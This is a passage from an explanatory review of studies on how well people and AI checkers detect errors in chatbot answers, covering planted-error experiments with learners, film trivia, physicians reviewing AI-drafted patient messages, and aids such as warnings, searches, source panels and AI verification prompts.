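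Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. Agreement with the chatbot can rise without accuracy falling by as much, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. People with the warm chatbot did not look things up significantly less often either. Whether people looked things up seemed to depend on personal habit, since 82 people opened ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never did.

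The difference between the two chatbots may have been too small to have much effect. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the warm one 5.7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.8, so even the neutral one seemed fairly warm. According to Yazan and colleagues, Anderl and colleagues had found in 2024 that people considered information more credible, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies in it, when it came in a chatbot conversation rather than in a more impersonal static text like a Wikipedia article.

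### Work that looks finished

Users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, seem to question its work less when it produces what looks like a finished product. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used AI models to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude made what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

| What users did | Difference when Claude made an artifact |
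|---|---|
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 percentage points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |

These users gave more instructions than other users, so they weren't generally careless, but they questioned the result less often. The largest drop was in pointing out missing context, the closest of these behaviors to noticing an omission.

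One explanation is that people treat work as finished when it looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the appearance of an app, and that users may have tested a program or shown a draft to a colleague without mentioning it in the conversation. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because people who ask for an artifact have different tasks from people who ask a question. It also doesn't account for whether the artifacts had errors or missing context for users to point out.

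## Does knowing the subject protect a reader?

Knowing the subject helps people catch errors, but even experts miss many. In one study, people learning statistics reported about 15% of the errors researchers had planted in a chatbot's replies. In another, physicians failed to fix about two-thirds of the flawed messages an AI had drafted for them. The studies involved different tasks and errors, so comparing these figures doesn't show how much expertise helps.

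### Learners with a faulty chatbot

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 177 college students and adult learners taking an online lesson in introductory statistics. Participants worked through practice problems and could ask a chatbot for help at any time, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university. They could also use an online textbook and search the web.

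The team had programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the lesson's topics. Every reply had a button for reporting problems. The team told participants to report anything wrong they noticed and paid them a small bonus for doing so.

These are much better conditions for catching errors than most chatbot users have. Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made none.

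Some participants may have noticed an error without pressing the button, so the true rate of noticing could be higher than 15%. But if many people had silently rejected the wrong information, their scores would probably not have fallen by more than half.

The comparison group presumably got correct help from its chatbot, so the fall in scores reflects the loss of that help as well as the harm from the errors. The study was also quasi-experimental, which usually means researchers didn't assign people to groups entirely at random. We can't calculate d′ because we don't know how often participants reported sound replies as wrong.

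In surveys and interviews, some participants said they checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This works badly for beginners, who may not notice a conflict. Suppose a chatbot says that the median of 3, 4 and 11 is 6. The median is the middle value, so the right answer is 4. The chatbot has given the mean (18 ÷ 3 = 6).

| What the learner knows | What happens when they read "6" |
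|---|---|
| Has never heard of the median | They have nothing to compare it with |
| Thinks the median is the mean | They work out 6 and conclude that the chatbot is right |
| Knows that the median is the middle value | They see that it should be 4 |

The learner in the second row is worse off than the learner in the first, because checking has made them more confident in a wrong answer.

Other participants accepted replies because they were new to the topic and felt the chatbot knew better. Li adds that chatbots seem competent because they sound eloquent and confident. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

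The errors also affected some groups more than others.

| Group | How they differed from other participants |
|---|---|
| People with less experience of chatbots | Less likely to report errors |
| Non-native English speakers | Less likely to report errors |
| People who knew less about statistics | Practice scores fell more |
| Women | Practice scores fell more |

Stevens News doesn't say how large these differences were. It links knowledge of statistics to practice scores but not to reporting errors. Both findings could be right, because someone who already knows how to find a median can ignore the chatbot and solve the problem, whether or not they report the mistake. Knowledge may therefore protect people's own work more than it protects the next person who asks the chatbot the same question.

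Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered participants' belief in their own ability. Perhaps some learners blamed themselves for wrong answers that came from the chatbot, as a few students did in the experiment by Bo and colleagues.

Li suggests introducing chatbots only once students know the basics of a topic and are preparing for a test. This makes sense, though the study didn't compare early with late use. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) have since tried changing the chatbot itself.

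Readers who know only a little about a subject can still catch an error if what they know bears on it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes a conversation in which ChatGPT calculated the mean of some scores as 11. The student asked whether it wasn't 12.167, and ChatGPT apologized and corrected itself. Another student had a problem about two sets of numbers, 1 to 6 and 6 to 9. ChatGPT's solution overlooked that 6 was in both sets, and the student asked whether that affected the answer.

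The first student seems to have already had the right number. The second only had to notice that the sets overlapped and suspect that this mattered, which is easier than solving the problem. These two successes don't show how many similar mistakes other students accepted.

### Details that readers can't work out

A reader who understands medians can work out that 6 is wrong, but anyone checking what car a film character drives has to remember it or look it up.

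In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked questions of this kind in five experiments with 3,132 people. All six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

The team chose details that are rarely mentioned online, so that Step 3.5 Flash, the AI model used in the experiments, would almost always get them wrong. For example, Monica in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. Depending on the version they saw, participants read that she drives a Fiat 500, a vintage Fiat 600 or an Alfa Romeo. The Alfa Romeo answer also said that Monica Bellucci plays the part. Someone who had seen the film could have recognized this as false, because Paola Cortellesi plays Monica.

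When people could consult the chatbot, the share of responses that were blank or "I don't know" fell from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. The other three experiments also recorded how many answers were correct. The table shows their results for participants with no money at stake. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages.

| Out of 100 questions | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
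|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| "I don't know" | About 28 | About 1 |
| Wrong answers | About 45 | About 89 |

Access to the chatbot nearly doubled the number of wrong answers. Of the 44 extra wrong answers, about 26 replaced "I don't know" and about 18 replaced correct answers. In the one experiment that measured it, people's confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without the chatbot and 76 with it.

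Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the chatbot was usually wrong, but the participants weren't in a position to know that. If they thought the chatbot was usually right, using its answer was reasonable, especially when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

Other participants did have something to lose. They gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". If *p* is the probability that the chatbot's answer is right, using it earns on average

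10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents

which is positive whenever *p* is above 50%. So even with money at stake, anyone who thought the chatbot was more likely to be right than wrong should have used its answer. The mistake was believing that, not failing to weigh the risk.

The payments made people more careful. In the two experiments where participants chose whether to consult the chatbot, those with money at stake consulted it somewhat less often (4.9 times instead of 5.4 in one, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other, out of six questions). With the chatbot, they answered 14–17% of the questions correctly, which was better than without payments but well below the 27–33% that paid participants got right without the chatbot. They said "I don't know" only 2–8% of the time, compared with 21–41% without it.

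The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, it appeared automatically beside each question, much as AI summaries do in search engines. Among people with no money at stake, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

People with a chatbot lost about two-thirds of the correct answers they would have given on their own, which is the finding most relevant to whether knowledge protects a reader. Some of those answers would have been lucky guesses about colors, but others would presumably have come from people who half remembered the film and deferred to the chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues say the effect held for both famous and obscure films, though they give no figures for individual films and didn't report who had seen them. They also didn't ask whether anyone had doubted the advice, so the experiments measured whether people relied on it, not whether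 they noticed it was wrong.

Newer models do better on these questions. When the team tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three got Monica's car wrong but often answered the other questions correctly. The 9.2% therefore results from choosing a chatbot that would fail, and people who ask a current assistant about films should do much better.

### Physicians checking drafted replies

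In 2025, Biro, Ratwani and their colleagues published a study in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Biro and Ratwani describe it in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

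According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 physicians did not adequately address each of the four errors. Only one fixed them all.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 15 of the 20 physicians missed an omission in one draft. The patient was a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which acids build up in the blood because the body lacks insulin. The condition can cause vomiting and stomach pain, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

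PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts on average. With 20 physicians and four drafts, that is about 53 misses out of 80. Subtracting the 15 misses already given for one draft leaves about 38, or an estimated average of 13 for each of the other three.

| What was wrong with the draft | Kind of error | Physicians who missed it |
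|---|---|---|
| A typing error in the name of a medicine | Factual slip | About 13 of 20 |
| Out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Factual slip | About 13 of 20 |
| No recognition that signs of a possible blood clot were urgent | Omission | About 13 of 20 |
| No mention of possible ketoacidosis | Omission | 15 of 20 |

The classification is approximate. A draft that treats a possible blood clot as less urgent than it is could also count as flawed reasoning.

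A difference of two physicians is far too small to show that any of these errors was harder to catch than the others. If 15 out of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. If 13 out of 20 miss it, the range is 41% to 85%. Each kind of error also appeared in only two drafts, so even a large difference might have been due to the particular messages. This seems to be the experiment Fox and colleagues cited as evidence that physicians catch omissions about as often as other errors, in which case that evidence comes from 20 people and four messages.

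The high overall miss rate is better supported, because it combines 80 decisions. But it doesn't separate errors the physicians failed to notice from errors they noticed and didn't correct. A physician could notice a misspelled medicine and leave it because the patient would understand anyway, though it is harder to imagine one knowingly leaving an error in the case of a child with ketoacidosis.

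Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unchanged. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, at least four per draft must have changed something else and left the error in. They had read the draft closely enough to want to improve it, so carelessness alone can't explain the misses.

After the task, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, according to PcMED Project. All but one had just sent a patient a message containing an error. People who miss errors have no reason to think less of the AI, so experts' satisfaction with an AI tool is poor evidence that they are catching its mistakes.

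Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations from earlier research. Seeing a plausible diagnosis can make it harder to think of a less common one. Physicians may also be less critical of a draft that agrees with what they expect, watch a mostly reliable system less closely, or rely on it because they are overworked. Primary care physicians get almost 50 messages from patients a day, so overwork could matter even more in a real clinic. The experiment didn't test these explanations against each other.

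The study also had no comparison group of people without medical training. Such people would probably have missed more, at least with the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, but the study doesn't show how much more.

### Which errors does knowledge expose?

Expertise should help most with facts and rules that the expert uses regularly, as when a pharmacist reads the wrong answers about paracetamol at the beginning of this comparison.

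| What is wrong with the answer | Would a pharmacist be able to tell from memory? |
|---|---|
| It sets the limit at twelve tablets in 24 hours | Yes, because the limit of eight is routine knowledge |
| It says that the limit starts again at midnight | Yes, because pharmacists know that it covers any 24 hours |
| It leaves out the warning about cold remedies | Yes, because pharmacists give customers this warning |
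| It cites the invented Northgate trial | Probably not, because nobody knows every trial |

The first two errors are false general claims, which conflict directly with what the pharmacist knows. Tutors are in a similar position with school mathematics. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised an AI tutor called LearnLM. One of its drafts gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the supervising tutor corrected it to 3. The tutors flagged factual errors in only five of 3,617 drafts, but that count excludes any errors they missed.

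Knowledge helps readers notice a missing warning in a different way, by giving them a list of what the answer should contain. In the study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, the students who knew a lot about bicycles may have had such a list in mind.

But an expert has to think of the missing item at the right moment, and the physicians' results show how often experts can fail to do so. They surely knew about ketoacidosis, but the draft didn't mention it and offered an ordinary explanation for the child's symptoms, a stomach virus. Without the draft, more of them might have thought of diabetes. Researchers could test this by asking half the physicians to write down the possible diagnoses before they see the AI's reply. If those physicians caught many more omissions, the problem would be that the draft keeps experts from using what they know.

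Expertise gives much less protection when the error is in a detail that even specialists look up. The lawyers in the California insurance case knew the law, and the reviewers at NeurIPS knew their field, but the invented court decisions and papers looked like real ones they hadn't read. Specialists have the same trouble with an exact figure from one study or one patient's blood test result, and film experts would have it with Monica's car if they had never noticed the car.

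Some errors also look close to an expert's specialty but fall outside it. The experienced teachers who evaluated AI ratings of teaching videos all accepted a false statement about when cells copy their DNA.

When facts change, an expert may not notice that an answer is outdated because they remember the old version. A physician who learned last year's COVID-19 vaccination guidance could read an out-of-date draft and find that it matches what they remember. A patient with no medical knowledge might have looked up the current advice because they didn't know it.

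## Which errors do warnings, sources, searches and AI checkers help people catch?

In experiments, warnings, web searches and marked sources have all made people more doubtful of false statements. None of these experiments shows that such aids help people notice omissions, and AI models that check answers also miss omissions more often than other errors.

### What people say they do

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the population on age, gender, race, region and income. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

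The survey team also asked people to describe in their own words whether they check AI results and, if so, why and how. They received 890 usable answers.

| What people wrote | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| They check at least sometimes | 75% |
| They "always" check (included in the 75%) | 13% |
| They check rarely or never | 24% |
| They compare the result with other sources | 25% |
| They check when something looks suspicious | 11% |

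The 75% is a share of those who answered this question, not of the whole sample, 37% of whom didn't use generative AI. It is also self-reported. The last two figures are probably too low, because they count only people who thought to mention these habits.

Some people said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only when a result looks suspicious may never check an answer whose errors are hard to see.

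The survey asked how often AI answers have five kinds of mistake: wrong facts, made-up information, contradictions of experts, typing or grammatical errors, and failures to follow instructions. It didn't ask about leaving out something important, so it can't show whether people expect omissions.

### Warnings

Kelley and colleagues also showed people sample notices about AI and had them highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful. Four people liked "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it, compared with 1.5 for "but AI can make mistakes". The team recommends that companies tell users how to check answers instead of repeating vague warnings.

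That advice may be sound, but the exercise measured which notices people like, not which ones help them catch errors. Nobody has shown that "Verify the results" makes more people check an answer. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people caught slightly more errors after a general warning of the kind that the participants in this exercise disliked. Some of Kelley's team work for Google, which sells AI products and has its own reasons to prefer friendlier notices.

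A general warning also doesn't show where the error is. If the paracetamol answer is missing its sentence about cold remedies, a reader who has been warned that it may contain mistakes will probably recheck the remaining sentences, which are all true. A notice such as "This answer may not cover other medicines you take" would be more useful because it names the missing subject, but its writer has to know in advance what the answer is likely to leave out.

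### Looking things up

Readers can usually look up a false claim using the words in it, but an omission gives them no words to search for, as the wrong versions of the paracetamol answer show.

| What is wrong with the answer | What a reader might search for | What the search could show |
|---|---|---|
| It sets the limit at twelve tablets | "paracetamol maximum dose" | The limit is eight |
| It cites the invented Northgate trial | "Northgate trial paracetamol" | No trial with that name, though the search might have missed it |
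| It says the limit starts again at midnight | "paracetamol daily limit" | The limit covers any 24 hours, which the reader must compare with the claim |
| It leaves out the warning about cold remedies | Nothing in the answer suggests a search | |

Many search engines show the maximum dose above the results, so a reader checking that number can confirm it without opening a page that mentions cold remedies.

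Readers are more likely to find an omission if they search for their original question instead of the claims in the answer. A search for "how to take paracetamol safely" should lead to pages that mention cold remedies. The reader then has to compare two whole answers, which takes longer than confirming a number. This is an inference from how searches work, as the experiment on search results didn't test omissions.

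That experiment, *Catch Me if You Search*, had 560 participants in the United States. Each saw nine answers that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 had written to general questions. Three answers were genuine, three contained minor hallucinations and three contained major ones. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third group ran their own searches, starting from a suggested query that they could change, and uploaded a screenshot of what they found.

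| Group | Genuine answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Gap between genuine and minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 |
| Results provided | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

Search results roughly doubled the gap between people's ratings of genuine answers and minor hallucinations. Ratings of genuine answers didn't fall, so people were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Among people who searched for themselves, ratings of genuine answers rose slightly. The researchers couldn't explain why search results supplied with the answers didn't also raise these ratings, but they suggest that people may distrust an AI system that seems to confirm its own answer.

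The remaining trust in minor hallucinations is harder to explain. Their average rating stayed above the midpoint of 3, even though about 91% of the search results in both groups contained a correct answer. One possible reason is that a page can answer the question without mentioning the detail that is wrong. For example, a page on whether Napoleon was short may say that he was about average for his time without giving his height, so a reader couldn't use it to tell that 1.63 meters is wrong.

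People who said in a short questionnaire that they enjoy difficult thinking gave lower ratings to major hallucinations but not to minor ones. They were also more confident than other participants in all their ratings. So effort alone may not be enough to catch a small error, and it may make people more confident in a wrong judgment.

People in one group had to run their own searches, so the experiment shows what effect searching can have, but not how often people would choose to search. The results are also averages, so we can't tell what share of the hallucinations people rejected or compare the effect directly with that of a warning.

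Searching online to evaluate misinformation can also make people more likely to believe it, according to a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues cited in *Catch Me if You Search*. Searching could likewise make people more likely to believe an invented reference is real if other papers have cited it.

### Links to the evidence

A chatbot can save users a search by attaching evidence to each statement. Law and colleagues tested this with statements about visits to an online store. In each of two experiments, 30 people saw only the statements, 30 also saw the computer code and its results, and 30 saw a panel that listed the calculation's steps in plain terms.

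All ten statements in one experiment were correct. On the scale from −3 to +3, people rated their accuracy at an average of 0.93 without evidence, 2.44 with the code and 2.55 with the panel. These ratings can't show whether people checked the evidence or were just reassured by seeing it, because either would raise the ratings of correct statements.

In the other experiment, four of the ten statements counted as wrong.

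| What people saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| The statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The statement and the code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The statement and the panel | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The panel looks very effective, but it had an advantage over ordinary source links. When a statement was wrong, the system marked the mistake in red, both in the sentence and in the panel, so participants didn't need to find the error themselves. The −2.17 therefore shows that people believe a red mark, at least when the evidence beside it supports the mark.

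The code better shows what unmarked evidence can do. Seeing it lowered the average rating of wrong statements to about the middle of the scale, although 16 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at programming or had never done any. Some people found nothing wrong. One wrote, "The facts mostly matched the code outputs and calculations, so the insights appear accurate." On average, people who saw the code rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80, even though four of its ten statements were wrong, compared with 0.77 among those who saw the red marks.

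Two of the four statements were wrong because the calculation behind them lacked a step. One said that email brought in about 45% of the traffic from people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation included people of all ages. Without a red mark, a reader would have to notice that none of the steps in the panel selected an age group. That should be easier to notice than most omissions, because the statement mentions the age group and the reader can look for it among the steps. Law and colleagues report only one average for all four statements, so their results don't show whether people noticed missing steps less often than wrong figures.

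The links raised people's ratings of correct statements only, so there is no sign that they did harm. But the experiment was a weak test for harm, because nobody saw a wrong statement with an ordinary link that made it look well supported, which is the case that would worry a user of a real chatbot. Law's team describes a somewhat reassuring earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which found that clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers to factual questions and more on right ones.

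Source links, like searches, do little to help people notice what an answer leaves out. Each link is attached to a statement in the answer, so a missing warning has no link.

### AI models as checkers

Readers can also ask an AI model to check the answer. Park and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same explanations and yes-or-no question about errors that they had given people. Depending on the model, they caught 70–94% of the contradictions, 50–88% of the fabrications and 30–68% of the omissions. Omissions were also the hardest errors for people in the experiment to catch.

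Asking again doesn't help much. The team repeated the check five times on 50 explanations of each kind. The checker caught every contradiction each time and 95.6% of the fabrications on average, but only 28.4% of the omissions. If its chance of catching each omission had been 28.4% on every attempt, independently of the others, it would have caught 81% of them at least once in five attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.284)⁵ ≈ 0.81

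The checker caught only 42% of the omissions at least once. It tended to miss the same ones repeatedly, so a user who asks five times and gets no objection has less evidence that the answer is complete than it seems.

### Asking a more specific question

The wording of the question made a much larger difference. Park's team tried three versions. The first asked only about errors in general. The second defined omissions, contradictions and fabrications and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the checker to look for a missing premise that the verdict needed.

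| Question | Sound explanations flagged | Omissions caught | d′ for omissions | Contradictions caught | Fabrications caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an error? | 20% | 31% | 0.3 | 75% | 82% |
| Which of these three errors is there? | 20% | 79% | 1.6 | 98% | 99% |
| Is a necessary premise missing? | 50% | 90% | 1.3 | 82% | 80% |

With the most pointed question, the checker caught 90% of the omissions but also flagged half of the sound explanations. Its d′ was lower than with the question that included definitions, so the extra instruction made the checker more likely to object but no better at telling complete explanations from incomplete ones. It also made the checker miss more contradictions and fabrications.

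The false alarms matter even more when omissions are uncommon. Suppose ten of 100 explanations lack an important step and the other 90 are sound. The question with definitions would catch about eight of the ten and wrongly flag 18 sound explanations. The question about missing premises would catch nine and wrongly flag 45. A user would have to check 27 more false alarms to find one more omission.

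The results for the question with definitions are probably too favorable. Park and colleagues used an AI judge with the same definitions to confirm each planted error, and made a new version if the judge didn't find it. This would have removed many of the errors that such a judge misses. Still, the improvement from 31% to 79% is a good reason to tell a checker what kinds of error to look for.

We don't know whether more specific questions would help people as much. Park's participants all answered the general one.

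### Extra items and missing items

Lists give a clearer test of omissions than explanations do, because a step missing from an explanation may just be obvious. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied answer keys, which list every answer a grader should accept. In some tests, a mechanical rule determined exactly which items belonged.

In a similar made-up example, the task is to list every word with a double letter from *letter, planet, garden, summer, window, coffee*. The correct answer is *letter, summer, coffee*.

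| Faulty key | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|
| *letter, **planet**, summer, coffee* | Look at each word in the key and see that "planet" has no double letter |
| *letter, summer* | Go back to the original six words and find that "coffee" is missing |

Models caught planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted missing items, but that ratio somewhat overstates the gap because it doesn't account for false alarms. With mechanical rules, the models reported an extra item 30 percentage points more often when there was one than when the key was correct. For missing items, the increase was 9 points, which could have been due to chance.

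When the keys were lists of synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, the score for missing items was −27 points after subtracting false alarms. The models raised more false alarms about complete keys than they caught real gaps. This may be partly because WordNet leaves out some genuine synonyms, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so a key that counted as complete could have been missing a word.

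The same study suggests that omissions may be easier to catch if a model checks candidates one at a time, because models were much better at judging single candidates than at producing the whole list. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.93 when judging single words against a mechanical rule and 0.67 when listing all the words that fit. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model includes wrong items or leaves out right ones. With reasoning on, both scores were about 0.98.

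A user could take advantage of this by giving the checker a list. For an answer about paracetamol, they could paste in the warnings from the package leaflet and ask whether the answer mentions each one. This turns a search for something missing into yes-or-no questions. But someone who has the leaflet may no longer need the chatbot's answer, and the method won't reveal a warning that is also missing from the list.

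### When the checker rejects good answers

A checker that objects to almost everything will catch most errors, including omissions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) found models that behaved much like this. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software terms and made a faulty version of each, either by removing a phrase (an omission) or by replacing words with related but wrong ones (closer to a factual slip).

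The table shows four of the six models they tested, counting GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning as two.

| Model | Correct definitions rejected | Removed phrases caught | d′ | Replaced words caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% | 48% | 0.6 | 83% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 67% | 94% | 1.1 | 99% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 84% | 94% | 0.6 | 99% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 90% | 0.5 | 96% | 0.9 |

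Opus had by far the lowest detection rate for omissions, but the other models caught more partly because they rejected most definitions, right or wrong. Measured by d′, which accounts for this tendency, Opus was about as good as GPT-5.2 without reasoning and slightly better than Sonnet. All six models were worse at recognizing removed phrases than replaced words.

The test itself may have caused some of the rejections. The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print has a space for the definition but none for the term it defines, so the models may have had to guess what they were judging. Also, not every shortened definition is clearly wrong. In one case, the team removed "between the user and the system" from a definition of "conversational", and they admit that people would find the omission hard to notice too.

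The models' explanations suggest one reason they miss omissions. A standard definition of "standby redundancy" describes spare parts that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 accepted a version without the quoted words, but its explanation mentioned the failure of the primary element. It had filled in the missing information from what it already knew, as a knowledgeable person might without thinking. In other cases, Opus pointed out that something was missing and accepted the definition anyway.

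Using several models doesn't catch every error. All six models missed the same 69 faulty definitions, 62 of which lacked a phrase.

False alarms can waste time, and they can also lead someone who trusts the checker to replace a correct statement with a false one. The team read a sample of 50 correct definitions that each model had rejected. The reasons given were wrong in 38% of cases for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and in 86–98% for the others. Many of the reasons described faults that did not exist.

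Chen and colleagues found the same problem in programming, where people sometimes ask a model to write the tests that decide whether a program works. Tests written by the open models they studied accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, often because the tests imposed requirements that nobody had asked for. To fix this, the team ran each set of tests on a program known to be correct and discarded the set if it rejected that program. For most models, this cut the share of correct programs rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the sets of tests were kept.

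A user could try something similar by giving the checker a text they know is sound, such as the NHS page on paracetamol. If it reports serious errors there, the errors it reports in the chatbot's answer are weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

### What readers do with a checker's verdict

These tests measured what the AI checkers caught, not whether people who used the checkers made fewer mistakes. In the experiments by Si and colleagues and by DeVerna and colleagues, AI fact-checks sometimes led people to the wrong conclusion.

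In Law's experiment, people rated the statements marked in red −2.17 and the unmarked ones 2.79, so they seem to have accepted the marks almost completely. This worked because the marks were always right. But if a checker misses an omission, it will leave the answer unmarked. Readers may take this as confirmation that nothing is missing, and be more confident in the incomplete answer than if they had never used the checker.

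The table below compares the aids. A dash means that the studies discussed in this comparison didn't test the combination, not that nobody has.

| Aid | Fabrications and factual slips | Omissions | Contradictions and flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning (Nahar and colleagues) | Small improvement in detection | – | – |
| Web search (*Catch Me if You Search*) | Lower accuracy ratings for false answers, little change for genuine ones | – | – |
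| Evidence panel with errors marked in red (Law and colleagues) | Much lower ratings for wrong statements | Tested, but not reported separately | – |
| AI checker with a general question (Park and colleagues) | Caught 50–88% of fabrications; no separate test of factual slips | Caught 30–68% | Caught 70–94% of contradictions; no separate test of flawed reasoning |
| AI checker for definitions (Ejaz and colleagues) | Caught 83–99% of replaced words, but rejected 25–84% of correct definitions | Caught 48–94% of removed phrases, with the same false alarms | – |
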